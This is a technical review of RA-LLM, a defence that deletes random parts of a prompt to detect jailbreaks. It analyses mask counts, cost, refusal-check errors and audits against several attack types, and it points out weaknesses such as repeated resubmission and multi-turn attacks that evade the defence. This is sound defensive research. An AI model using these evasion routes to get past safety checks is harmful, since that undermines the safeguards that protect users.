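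A researcher could separate these cases by running 500 masks once on each of the 150 prompts and recording each prompt's share of Fails. The binomial formula would then give the expected ASR for any smaller n and any t, with far less noise than a fresh run of 10 or 20 masks, and only a change in p would require new trials. At 0.46 seconds per trial, the full run would take a little under ten hours on the graphics card that Cao and colleagues used.

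### Time and token cost

The average delay of 3.93 seconds on Vicuna understates the delay for harmless prompts, because attack prompts exit early and lower the average. The gap is wider on Guanaco, where a normal response takes 30.36 seconds. Early exit cut the average added time there from 12.84 seconds to 3.76, but a harmless question that draws no Fail still adds about 10.9 seconds, nearly three times that average.

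The price in tokens follows from a short formula. Let a be the number of tokens in the prompt, b the number in a full reply, and w the price of an output token divided by the price of an input token. Each trial reads (1 − p)a tokens and writes at most ten, so for a full run:

extra cost / normal cost = n[(1 − p)a + 10w] / (a + bw)

Cao and colleagues used their own averages, a = 22.58 and b = 275.25. At the prices at the time, w was 2 for GPT-4 and 4/3 for GPT-3.5, which gives ratios of 1.25 and 1.50. Later price cuts affect the ratio only if they change w. For example, if output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the ratio falls to 0.94, because the long reply makes up more of the normal bill.

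Prompt length has a larger effect. With GPT-4's w of 2 and the same reply length, a 500-token prompt costs about seven times as much to check as to answer, and for very long prompts the ratio approaches n(1 − p), or 14. The published ratios therefore apply to short questions and would badly underestimate the cost of checking a pasted document. The ten-token limit also works only if a refusal comes at the start of the reply. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers would have to finish that reasoning in every trial.

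### Tests by other researchers

The broadest independent test comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, a benchmark of 342 harmful requests. They ran 29 defences, including RA-LLM, against 19 attacks on Vicuna-7B. Averaged over all the attacks, RA-LLM had the lowest ASR of the 29, at about 13%, compared with 51% for the undefended model. Next came a method that adds examples of safe behaviour to the prompt, at about 15%. The average hides large differences between attacks:

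| Type of attack | No defence | RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised gibberish suffix | 58% | 2% |
| Fluent prompt, refined by a second model | 74% | 3% |
| Fluent prompt, evolved from a handwritten one | 50% | 15% |
| Adaptive template with a searched suffix | 72% | 52% |
| Request reworded in another tense | 54% | 35% |
| Request translated into a less common language | 25% | 18% |
| Request written in code | 17% | 17% |

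The last three rows plausibly share a cause. When a request is in a form that the model never learned to refuse, deleting a third of it does not expose anything the model would refuse, so θ stays low however many masks the operator draws.

The AutoDAN figure of 15% is much lower than the 42.0% that Cao and colleagues found on a model of the same family and size. The scoring may account for part of the gap. Chen and colleagues applied 19 scoring methods to the undefended model's responses, and two that look for fixed phrases gave success rates of 93% and 0% for the suffix attack. The undefended rates are averages over all 19 methods, so the two columns in the table are comparable only if Chen and colleagues scored the defended runs the same way. They also report no BAR for the defences, so a defence that refused nearly every prompt, harmful or not, would still have had a low attack success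 rate.

Wang and Jia reimplemented RA-LLM but deleted whole words instead of tokens and lowered the threshold t to 0.1. The attack success rate was 1% for optimised suffixes, 10% for AutoDAN and 32% for handwritten role-play. Cao and colleagues had found the handwritten prompts easier to stop than AutoDAN's, so which fluent attack is hardest to stop seems to depend on the set-up.

There is little evidence on newer models, and it is less favourable. In *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026), RA-LLM lowered the success rate of one existing attack on Llama-3.1-70B agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) by only one to six percentage points. The defence closest to RA-LLM in *Breaking the Assumptions* masks 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps. It lowered the mean ASR over six recent open models from 13.33% to 10.66%. Certified Semantic Smoothing did far better on Llama-3-8B,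 but it retrains the model. Chen and colleagues attacked commercial models as recent as GPT-5 but did not test any defence on them.

None of these tests varied the number of masks. The comparison of 10, 15 and 20 masks on Vicuna is the only direct measurement of that number's effect found so far for RA-LLM.

### Searching for a disruption instead of drawing one

Many random masks leave the attack intact. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, instead search for a change to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model, that makes the model refuse. They classify the prompt as a jailbreak as soon as one change produces a refusal, and let it pass if the search budget runs out first.

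They chose embeddings partly because the effect of deleting a word is hard to control. Removing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while removing "a" changes almost nothing. Disturbing the last token of the prompt worked better than disturbing random tokens or the most harmful words. Increasing the strength of the disturbance had an irregular effect. Refusals and unchanged answers alternated until the output turned to gibberish.

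To find shortcuts, Lin and colleagues searched exhaustively on 30 jailbreak prompts, using about an hour of graphics-card time for each, and collected about 1,000 disturbances that caused a refusal. Many of these moved the token's embedding close to one of a few "anchor" tokens, which differ between model families. The program therefore tries steps towards these anchors first, then searches at random. Limited to 50 attempts, it detected about 90% of the jailbreak prompts.

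On Vicuna-13B, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 1% for optimised suffixes and from 69% to 0% for prompts refined by a second model. For AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several strategies, it fell from 75% to 26% on Vicuna-13B and from 60% to 29% on Qwen2.5-7B. The false alarm rate on two sets of ordinary instructions was between 0% and 2%. Fluent attacks were the hardest to stop, as they were for random deletion on Vicuna.

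A single refusal is now enough to reject a prompt, so the verdict no longer depends on an estimate of θ. This amounts to a threshold of zero, and the program favours disturbances that are likely to cause a refusal. The method works only if harmless prompts almost never draw one. If 1% of random disturbances made the model refuse a harmless question, the method would reject that question about 40% of the time with 50 independent attempts and about 95% of the time with 300. Lin and colleagues report that exhaustive searches on harmless prompts found no disturbance that led to a refusal, though the false alarms show that exceptions exist. They plot the detection rate against the search budget but not the false alarm rate, which also can only rise as the budget grows.

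Harmless users' prompts again take the most attempts. The search needed on average 10.5 attempts on Vicuna, 2.7 on Llama 2 and 18 on Qwen2.5 to reach its final detection rate, but a harmless prompt uses up the whole budget. A budget of 50 attempts is about three times the 17 masks after which RA-LLM can release a prompt.

An operator also needs access to the model's internals to disturb its embeddings. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 don't provide this access, so Lin and colleagues ran the search on an open model and turned the successful disturbances into word substitutions. Testing a single substituted prompt detected only 18% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks on GPT-4.1 and 22% on Gemini-2.5. Trying many substitutions and rejecting the prompt if any of them drew a refusal raised these rates to 56% and 76%. Lin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this version, although each substitution adds another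 chance that a harmless question will be refused.

They compared their own defence with others, including SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, but not with RA-LLM. It is therefore unknown whether a search beats random deletion for the same number of model calls and rate of false alarms.

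## Repeated-sampling studies: how often a few samples give the same verdict as many

The number of masks matters mainly for prompts whose θ is near the threshold, and none of the experiments on RA-LLM measured how many such prompts there are. The closest evidence comes from studies in which researchers send a model the same unmasked prompt many times and count its refusals or unsafe answers. The randomness here comes from the model's choice of words. Some of these researchers call an unsafe answer a "failure", which is nearly the opposite of a Fail in the alignment check.

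### Twenty responses to each request

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Another language model then classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The judge was Llama 3.1 70B for a close study of Llama 3.1 8B, and Claude 3.5 Haiku for the comparison of all four models.

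Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label over the 20 responses. Larsen calls a request unstable if no label applied to at least 16 of its 20 responses, and 6.7% to 12.0% of requests were unstable. Most requests therefore had a refusal probability close to 0 or 1.

To test smaller samples, Larsen drew n of the 20 labels at random for each request to Llama 3.1 8B and compared their most common label with that of all 20.

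| Responses drawn | Same label as all 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |
| 20 | 100% |

The agreement is partly built in, because the smaller samples come from the same 20 responses that serve as the standard. It has to reach 100% at n = 20, whatever the model does. Suppose the model refused a request 12 times out of 20. If Larsen drew 15 of those responses, there would be a 95% chance that most were refusals. For 15 new responses, each with a 0.6 probability of being a refusal, the chance would be only 79%.

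The table also uses a different borderline from RA-LLM. With two labels, a majority vote is most likely to change between runs when the refusal probability is 0.5, while RA-LLM's verdict is most likely to change near 0.2. At 0.5, two majority votes often disagree, but RA-LLM's default rule of five Fails in 20 rejects the prompt 99% of the time. At 0.3, a majority vote of 20 samples goes against refusal in about 95% of runs, but the default rule wrongly accepts the prompt in 24%.

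Pooling four temperatures adds variation that an operator using only one would not see. When the temperature was fixed, a single response agreed with the majority across the five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

Some of the instability also comes from the labels. The alignment check has only two outcomes, and reducing Larsen's labels to two made them more stable. The average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8% when it was counted as full compliance. The Claude judge was also inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at temperature 0 to 154 of the requests, and the judge labelled identical responses differently in nine of those cases. RA-LLM's string comparison, by contrast, always gives the same result for the same text.

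Even at temperature 0, a model does not always give the same response to the same prompt. Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly from run to run and that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed. It attributes this to the way servers process several requests together. The grouping affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Under a few masks, a model at temperature 0 may therefore have a refusal probability strictly between 0 and 1.

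The share of requests that were unstable varied widely by topic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. These figures imply slightly more unstable requests than the overall totals do, so they are best read as approximate. The share of borderline prompts probably depends heavily on what users ask about.

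### How often two runs would disagree

The rejection curve turns a distribution of θ into a flip rate, the share of prompts that get different verdicts in two independent runs. If R(θ) is the probability of rejection, one run rejects and the other releases with probability

2 × R(θ) × [1 − R(θ)]

and the flip rate is the average of this over all prompts.

Suppose 90% of prompts have a θ near 0 or 1 and 10% have a θ near the threshold of 0.2. With 20 masks and the five-Fail rule, R(0.2) is 0.37, so the verdict on a prompt exactly at the threshold flips with probability 2 × 0.37 × 0.63, or about 0.47. If all the borderline prompts are exactly at the threshold, about 4.7% of all verdicts flip. The other 90% would add only about half a percentage point, even if they all had a θ of 0.05.

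The result depends on where exactly the borderline prompts lie:

| θ of the borderline 10% | Flips among all prompts, 20 masks | 100 masks |
|---|---|---|
| All exactly 0.2 | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.3 | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The last row is closest to what Larsen measured. With two labels, a request that the model refuses in exactly 20% of its responses gets the same label in 16 out of 20, so it counts as stable. Larsen's 7% to 12% therefore supports the size of the borderline group in this example, but not its placement at a refusal rate of 0.2.

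Verdicts can be wrong even when the flip rate is low. At θ = 0.25, where the exact rule rejects the prompt, both runs release it 17% of the time.

### Three responses against a hundred

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared a shallow test with a deep one on the same 90 prompts and four models. At temperature 0, the shallow test used three responses per prompt and the deep one 100. (Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a shorter version, gives about 225 prompts, a number that the longer paper uses only to illustrate costs.)

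In the shallow test, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.989 and 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the deep test, 7.8% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses were unsafe or incoherent, compared with 19.5% of Gemma's. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide large differences between models.

Sampling depth alone is unlikely to explain this, so the two tests probably differed in some other way. Averaging three responses per prompt instead of 100 adds noise but not bias. On the shallow test's scale, which gives half a point for a response that neither refuses nor does direct harm, Gemma's responses in the deep test score about 0.876. The difference of 0.10 between the tests is about six standard errors for 90 prompts with three responses each.

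The share of prompts with no unsafe answer fell for all four models as more responses were sampled per prompt. If a prompt draws an unsafe answer 1% of the time, three responses will include at least one unsafe answer in 3% of tests, and 100 responses will in 63%.

Broadwater also reports that the estimates settle after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt, with diminishing returns after that. The plotted estimates are averages over many prompts, though, and these settle much sooner than the estimate for any one prompt. An operator has to decide about one prompt at a time, so the result doesn't show that RA-LLM's default of 20 is enough. For a single prompt with a probability of 0.2, the standard error is still 0.057 after 50 responses.

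### Waiting for a rare answer

A different approach is to count how many responses it takes to get the first unsafe one, as Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) do in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. If responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability u, the first unsafe one arrives at response j with probability

(1 − u)^(j − 1) × u

If each response has probability u of being unsafe, the number of responses sampled up to and including the first unsafe one follows a geometric distribution, with an average of 1/u. At u = 0.01, 20 responses contain no unsafe answer 82% of the time, and it takes 299 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At u = one in a million, it takes about three million responses to have the same chance.

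Davidov and colleagues generated about 30 million responses with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, but still had to stop at 2,400 per prompt in their final test. If one response in a million is unsafe, a sample of that size would contain an unsafe response for about one prompt in 400. They therefore train a second model to predict a lower bound on how many responses it takes to get the first unsafe one. The bound should hold for 90% of prompts.

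Such small probabilities seem to be common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once at temperature 0. When sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

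The share of requests with at least one bad answer is a poor measure of how likely such an answer is, and it depends heavily on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test with 100 responses to each of 50 requests. The share with at least one "success", meaning a bad answer, was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge.

RA-LLM doesn't need to detect probabilities this small, because a θ of 0.01 and a θ of one in a million both lead to release. The waiting time matters more when an attacker sends the same prompt repeatedly. If each submission gets new masks and the model always answers the intact prompt, an attack with θ = 0.3 gets past the five-Fail rule after about four submissions on average. At θ = 0.4 it takes about 20, and at θ = 0.5 about 170. An operator could prevent this by deriving the random seed from the prompt's text, so that the attacker would have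 to change the prompt to get new masks.

### When responses are not independent

The geometric and binomial formulas both assume independent responses. Davidov and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when a chatbot asked to regenerate an answer is influenced by its earlier attempts, or when an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal, which changes the probability from one attempt to the next. Broadwater treats independence as a practical approximation because responses from the same service can share temporary server conditions, and warns that the calculated uncertainty may be too small.

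Models that write out their reasoning before answering provide another example. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) measured how much the harmfulness of repeated responses varied with new reasoning each time and with the reasoning held fixed. Fixing the reasoning reduced the standard deviation in all four models and roughly halved it in two. Several answers generated from one reasoning text are therefore like several responses to one mask, so the variance formula for grouped responses applies. Generating only one response per mask avoids this grouping, because the model writes new reasoning each time.

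### Stopping when an average is precise enough

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation early. After each batch of results, the tool calculates a Bayesian credible interval, a range that contains the unknown value with a stated probability, given the data and a prior assumption about likely values. In the main experiment, it stopped the evaluation once the 97% interval for the average score was narrower than 0.05.

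Pilditch tried it on nine combinations of score type and performance level, almost all with 200 questions and ten responses to each. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned trials, and its scores differed from the full runs' scores by 0.006 on average. For yes-or-no scores, the kind that the alignment check produces, it would have saved 59% to 84%. Scores in the middle of the range needed the most trials because their variance is highest. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that it doesn't stop before a rare success can appear.

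These savings apply to averages over many questions. Someone measuring RA-LLM's attack success rate on a test set could use the tool directly, but data from other prompts can't make a live verdict on one prompt more precise in the same way.

Pilditch argues that Bayesian intervals remain valid no matter when the evaluator stops sampling, because they depend only on the prior and the data. But they do not guarantee a fixed error rate over repeated runs. In one of his simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value only about 80% of the time. For a masking defence, the natural prior would be the distribution of θ across the prompts that users send. If an operator knew that few prompts have a θ near 0.2, a small number of masks would often be enough for a confident verdict, though a wrong prior could make the operator overconfident.

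### From unmasked to masked prompts

For a given refusal probability, the sampling error is the same with or without masks, as long as each response uses a new mask. But the distribution of probabilities across prompts may differ, because deletion changes the text that the model sees.

Suppose a model answers a jailbreak prompt every time it is repeated. If half of all masks break the attack and the model always refuses the result, θ is 0.5. If a fifth of them do, θ is 0.2, exactly the threshold. A prompt that gets the same response every time it is repeated can therefore still get a different verdict from one masked run to the next.

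Angell and colleagues provide indirect evidence that such changes can be large. They had another model rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the rewrites more likely to get a harmful answer. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B was 0.0002 in the original wording and 0.45 in the most harmful rewrite. If rewording can have this much effect, the refusal probability probably also varies a lot between masks of the same prompt. However, 0.45 is the highest of 25 results, and masking, unlike paraphrasing, may destroy the prompt's meaning.

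The prompts also differ. Larsen used plain harmful requests, most of which the models refused. RA-LLM would reject the refused requests before drawing any masks, so the prompts that reach its masking stage are mainly harmless questions and successful attacks. The share of borderline cases among these may be quite different.

None of these studies reports the distribution of θ under masking. The closest evidence is Cao and colleagues' comparison of two thresholds, which suggests that about 5% of their working attacks on Vicuna had an estimate between 0.2 and 0.35. They used only 20 masks per prompt, so sampling error could have moved prompts into or out of that range.

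## Audits: errors that more samples do not remove

More masks bring θ̂ closer to θ, but the operator wants to know whether the request is harmful, and θ can be an unreliable measure of that. The check may misclassify the model's responses, or deleting words may not have the effect that the defence relies on. Both problems affect θ itself, so taking more samples does not remove the error they cause.

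### How errors in the check change θ

The true refusal rate, θ*, is the share of masked prompts that the model refuses. The check's sensitivity, Se, is the share of refusals that it marks as Fail. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of all other responses that it marks as Pass.

A Fail can come from a refusal that the check catches, with probability Se·θ*, or from another response that it mistakes for a refusal, with probability (1 − Sp)(1 − θ*). Adding the two gives:

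θ = Se·θ* + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the same equation, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95. A true refusal rate of 0.05 then gives θ = 0.045 + 0.0475, or about 0.09, and slightly more than half of the Fails are false. With 20 masks and the five-Fail rule, the chance of rejecting such a prompt rises from 0.3% to 3%. The threshold of 0.2 on θ corresponds to a true refusal rate of (0.2 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 0.18. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of one third, so θ is too high below that rate and too low above it.

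### Phrase matching compared with human readers

Real checks can be much less accurate than this. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to design toxic proteins. Two people labelled 200 of the responses as refusals or compliance and settled their disagreements by discussion. A list of 31 common refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", caught only 53 of the 94 refusals and wrongly flagged four of the 106 other responses. Most of the refusals it missed used indirect wording.

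Quan and colleagues also tested two language models as judges, GPT-4o and a smaller one that other researchers had trained on human refusal labels for a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. Putting their results into the equation shows what a threshold of 0.2 would mean with each check:

| Check | Refusals caught (Se) | Other responses passed (Sp) | θ if the model never refuses | θ if it always refuses | True rate at which θ = 0.2 |
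|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 56.4% | 96.2% | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 98.1% | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 92.6% | 87.7% | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.10 |

When the model refuses a prompt for a quarter of all masks, the phrase list gives a θ of only 0.17. A perfect check would put θ above the threshold, and the defence would reject the prompt almost every time with 1,000 masks. With the phrase list, the defence rejects it in 24% of runs with 20 masks and in fewer than 1% with 1,000. More sampling makes the verdict worse because it removes the random errors that sometimes led to the right verdict.

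These figures do not carry over directly to RA-LLM. Quan and colleagues searched whole responses to intact requests, while RA-LLM searches about ten tokens of a response to a damaged prompt. The short search probably misses more refusals but makes fewer false matches. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), an audit of a bias test, a phrase filter flagged 67 responses as refusals, and a reader confirmed 63. All 54 flagged responses that opened with a refusal phrase were refusals. The four mistakes were among the 13 in which the phrase came later, inside a substantive answer. The audit covers only flagged responses, so it does not estimate how many refusals the filter missed.

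*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses phrase matching to count wrongful refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and justifies this with an earlier study in which three annotators largely agreed with the matches. On fine-tuned Gemma models, a standard safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, usually found fewer wrongful refusals than phrase matching. On the base model, which had no training in following instructions, phrase matching found fewer (0.4% against 3.2% for the classifier), because the model does not reliably use the standard wording. The accuracy of a phrase list therefore depends heavily on whether the model refuses in the expected words, and an operator should measure it again after changing models.

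A model judge does not always solve the problem either. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three annotators reviewed 500 responses that a small judge model, Gemma 3 4B, had labelled as refusals, and found by majority vote that 136 of them contained a substantive answer. A larger judge may do better, but to use one, RA-LLM would need an extra model call for each mask and probably more than ten tokens of each response.

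### When the model is only confused

The apples question from Cao and colleagues shows a different kind of mistake, in which the phrase match is correct but the apology has nothing to do with harm. For a single prompt, such mistakes can be far more common than an average Sp suggests.

Suppose a harmless question has one essential word, and the model apologises whenever that word is missing. Each mask deletes the word with a probability of about 0.3, so θ is about 0.3 even though the model never refuses the full question. With 20 masks, the five-Fail rule rejects the question in 76% of runs. With 100 masks, a rule that requires more than 20% Fails rejects it in 98%. If the question has two such words, about half of the masks delete at least one. The high benign answering rates in the RA-LLM experiments suggest that few ordinary search queries depend this heavily on one or two words, or that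 models seldom apologise when such words are missing.

A model may process the two kinds of refusal differently. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to different kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the direction for safety refusals was similar to the one for refusals to help with crime (a cosine similarity of 0.73) but not to the one for incomplete requests (0.13). When they removed the safety direction, the model refused none of the crime requests, but it still declined 34% of the incomplete requests and 45% of the ambiguous requests it had previously declined.

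The separation is only partial, since most refusals of incomplete requests disappeared too. Still, an operator with access to the model's internals might distinguish refusals caused by confusion from refusals of harmful requests more accurately than with a phrase list. Cao and colleagues suggest a reserved refusal token for the same purpose. The model would learn to produce it only for harmful requests, so an apology for a garbled question would no longer count as a Fail.

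### Correcting the count

If the operator knows Se and Sp, solving the equation for θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

estimate of θ* = (θ̂ + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for evaluations scored by a model, with Se and Sp estimated from responses that people have labelled.

For a verdict, the correction only moves the cutoff. With Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95, the corrected estimate exceeds 0.2 when θ̂ exceeds 0.22. That still takes five Fails out of 20, so no verdict changes. With the phrase list that Quan and colleagues tested, the cutoff for θ̂ falls to 0.14, so three Fails are enough. For a prompt that the model never refuses, this lower cutoff raises the chance of a wrongful rejection from under 0.1% to about 4%.

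The corrected estimate can also be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens when the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. With Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95, a run without a Fail gives −0.06. The operator can replace this with zero, but that does not show that the true rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a batch of conversations in which an automated judge reported no failures, and concludes that such a result puts no bound on the true rate without independent human labels.

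If the sensitivity Se is known, the true refusal rate θ* is at most θ/Se, because θ is at least Se·θ*. When none of twenty masks gives a Fail, the 95% upper limit on θ is 0.14. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.564 gives an upper limit of 0.25 on θ*, so even twenty masks with no Fails cannot establish that the true rate is below the threshold.

Sampling error also grows, because the correction divides it by Se + Sp − 1. This divisor is 0.85 in the first example but 0.53 for the phrase list, where it nearly doubles the standard error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the divisor is small. It also notes that reusing Se and Sp from one model on another assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both. With a phrase list, this assumption would fail if the models refuse in different words.

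Even on the same model, Se and Sp are estimates. The phrase list caught 53 of 94 refusals, which gives a 95% Wilson interval for Se of 46% to 66%. So even if Sp were known exactly, the true refusal rate at which the phrase list's rate reaches θ = 0.2 could be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.38. Only more labelled responses would narrow this range. For RA-LLM, these responses should be cut off after ten tokens and should come from masked prompts, including harmless ones.

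### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their first ten tokens may be something like "The user is asking how to", whether or not the model goes on to refuse. If the check reads only these tokens, Se is close to zero, hardly any response gets a Fail, and the defence lets nearly every prompt through. No correction can recover the true rate from that count. Apparently no one has published a measurement of a ten-token check on these models.

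Searching the reasoning for refusal phrases would not be reliable either, because the model may consider a reply such as "I can't help with that" and later drop it. In an example from Quan and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B considers whether a toxin request is safe, wrongly concludes that it is, and complies.

The check should therefore start at the beginning of the final answer. If the reasoning takes 500 tokens per trial, 20 trials generate 10,200 tokens instead of 200. Stopping the reasoning early would save tokens, but the model might answer differently, which would change θ.

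### An audit with fluent attacks

Random masking also relies on the assumption that deleting parts of a prompt breaks an attack but leaves a harmless request intact. The preprint *Breaking the Assumptions* tests such assumptions for six defences. The auditors collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts are fluent role-plays, personas and hypothetical scenarios, with no gibberish suffix to delete. The auditors ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and report that they fixed their predictions before looking at the results.

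Self-Denoised Smoothing, the defence that masks 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps, takes a majority vote over seven such copies. The auditors predicted that the model would rebuild the attack from the remaining 70%, so that the results would follow the undefended model's, plus some noise from the small vote. The table shows the ASR for this defence and two others that also vote over altered copies:

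| Model | No defence | Random character changes, 10 copies | Masking and infill, 7 copies | Rewording, 7 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 36% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 28% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1, Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean of all six | 13.33% | 15.17% | 10.66% | 16.00% |

The small fall in the mean under masking is the net result of two large changes in opposite directions. Granite's rate halved (p < 0.001). Phi-4's rose by half, though this could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.064). The fall in the mean, from 80 to 64 successes in 600, has a p-value of about 0.16.

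Granite's result fits the auditors' prediction poorly, because the rate should have stayed near 56% if the model had rebuilt each attack. The auditors suggest that the masks sometimes removed enough of the role-play to help, which is the effect RA-LLM depends on. They call Phi-4's 14-point rise under character changes the largest effect in the single-prompt tests, but Granite's 28-point fall is twice as large.

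That 14-point rise has a p-value of about 0.03. The audit makes 30 such comparisons between a model's defended and undefended rates and does not correct for multiple comparisons. If there were no real effects, one or two of the 30 p-values would still fall below 0.05 on average. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0017. Granite's fall meets that threshold, but neither of Phi-4's rises does.

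The data have other weaknesses. Of the 600 masking runs, 43 ended in errors, and the rates cover only the completed runs. The published test statistics match 100 runs each for Granite and Phi-4, so either the errors all occurred with the other four models or the tests did not account for them. Llama Guard 3 classified the attacks as successful or not, and three people checked only a subset of its labels. The auditors did not test RA-LLM or measure how often most of the defences refuse harmless requests.

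### Blocking the original response or voting over altered copies

The rises on Phi-4 may be partly chance, but a defence that votes over altered copies can raise the ASR. Suppose an undefended model always refuses an attack prompt as written but answers 60% of its altered copies. A majority vote over seven copies then lets the attack through 71% of the time, and a vote over 101 copies does so about 98% of the time. The defence causes these failures, and adding copies makes them more likely.

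RA-LLM cannot do this, because it either returns the model's response to the original prompt or refuses. Let a be the probability that the model answers the intact prompt, and R(θ) the probability of rejection at the masking stage. Since the masks are drawn independently of that answer, the probability that the user receives an answer is:

a × [1 − R(θ)]

This never exceeds a, whatever the prompt and the number of masks, even if an attacker who knows the defence chooses the prompt. Mistakes by the alignment check do not affect this bound. If the check misses a refusal of the intact prompt, at worst the user receives the refusal.

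If the model wrongly refuses a harmless question, RA-LLM always upholds the refusal, while a vote over altered copies might produce an answer.

Erase-and-check and perplexity filtering, as the auditors describe them, either block the original prompt or let it through, so neither should be able to raise the attack success rate (ASR). Yet the recorded ASR rose from 0% to 11% for DeepSeek-R1 with erase-and-check, and from 0% to 5% for Gemma 4 with the perplexity filter, even though the filter never flagged a prompt. Five of the 11 recorded increases occurred with these two defences. The auditors attribute an increase entirely to the defence when the model refused every undefended attack. For the five increases with these two defences, random variation in the responses, judging errors or some difference between the runs is a better explanation.

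The same causes could account for much of Phi-4's rise. But Phi-4's rate rose with all three voting defences and fell with both blocking ones, to 20% and 11%, as expected from their designs. The three increases are not independent evidence, though, because they share a baseline of 24 successes that may have been low by chance.

### Attacks that leave θ low

Four models refused every attack in the audit, so RA-LLM's first check would stop every attack on them if they refused again. The masks would matter only for the 24 prompts that succeeded on Phi-4 and the 56 that succeeded on Granite. Nobody seems to have measured θ for these 80 cases.

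The erase-and-check results suggest that it could be low for many of them. Erasing 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens from the end of a prompt gave the same mean ASR of 13.16%, although the 50% cut removed 198 tokens on average. In all 1,800 records, the shortened versions of a prompt counted either all as safe or all as unsafe. But cutting off the end differs from deleting scattered words, and Granite's lower rate under masking suggests that scattered gaps do break some of these attacks.

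If an attack has θ = 0.05, the five-Fail rule releases it in 99.7% of runs with 20 masks, and almost always with 1,000 masks if the threshold stays at the same proportion of Fails. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would also reject harmless prompts with the same θ. The AutoDAN prompts that got past RA-LLM on Vicuna may be such cases.

θ can also be low because the model has no objection for the masks to uncover. Of the 32 models that Quan and colleagues tested, 20 refused fewer than 5% of the toxin requests, and ten refused none. These were plain requests without a jailbreak, so RA-LLM would probably add little protection on these models.

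Attackers can also spread a harmful request over several messages. Another part of the audit tested this with four-turn conversations in which most of the messages looked harmless. The attacks succeeded in 42.1% of 6,000 conversations. The rate was 75.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 34.9% for Qwen 3.6, both of which had refused all 100 single prompts. RA-LLM tests one prompt at a time, and deleting words from a harmless-looking question usually leaves another one, so θ would probably be low at every turn.
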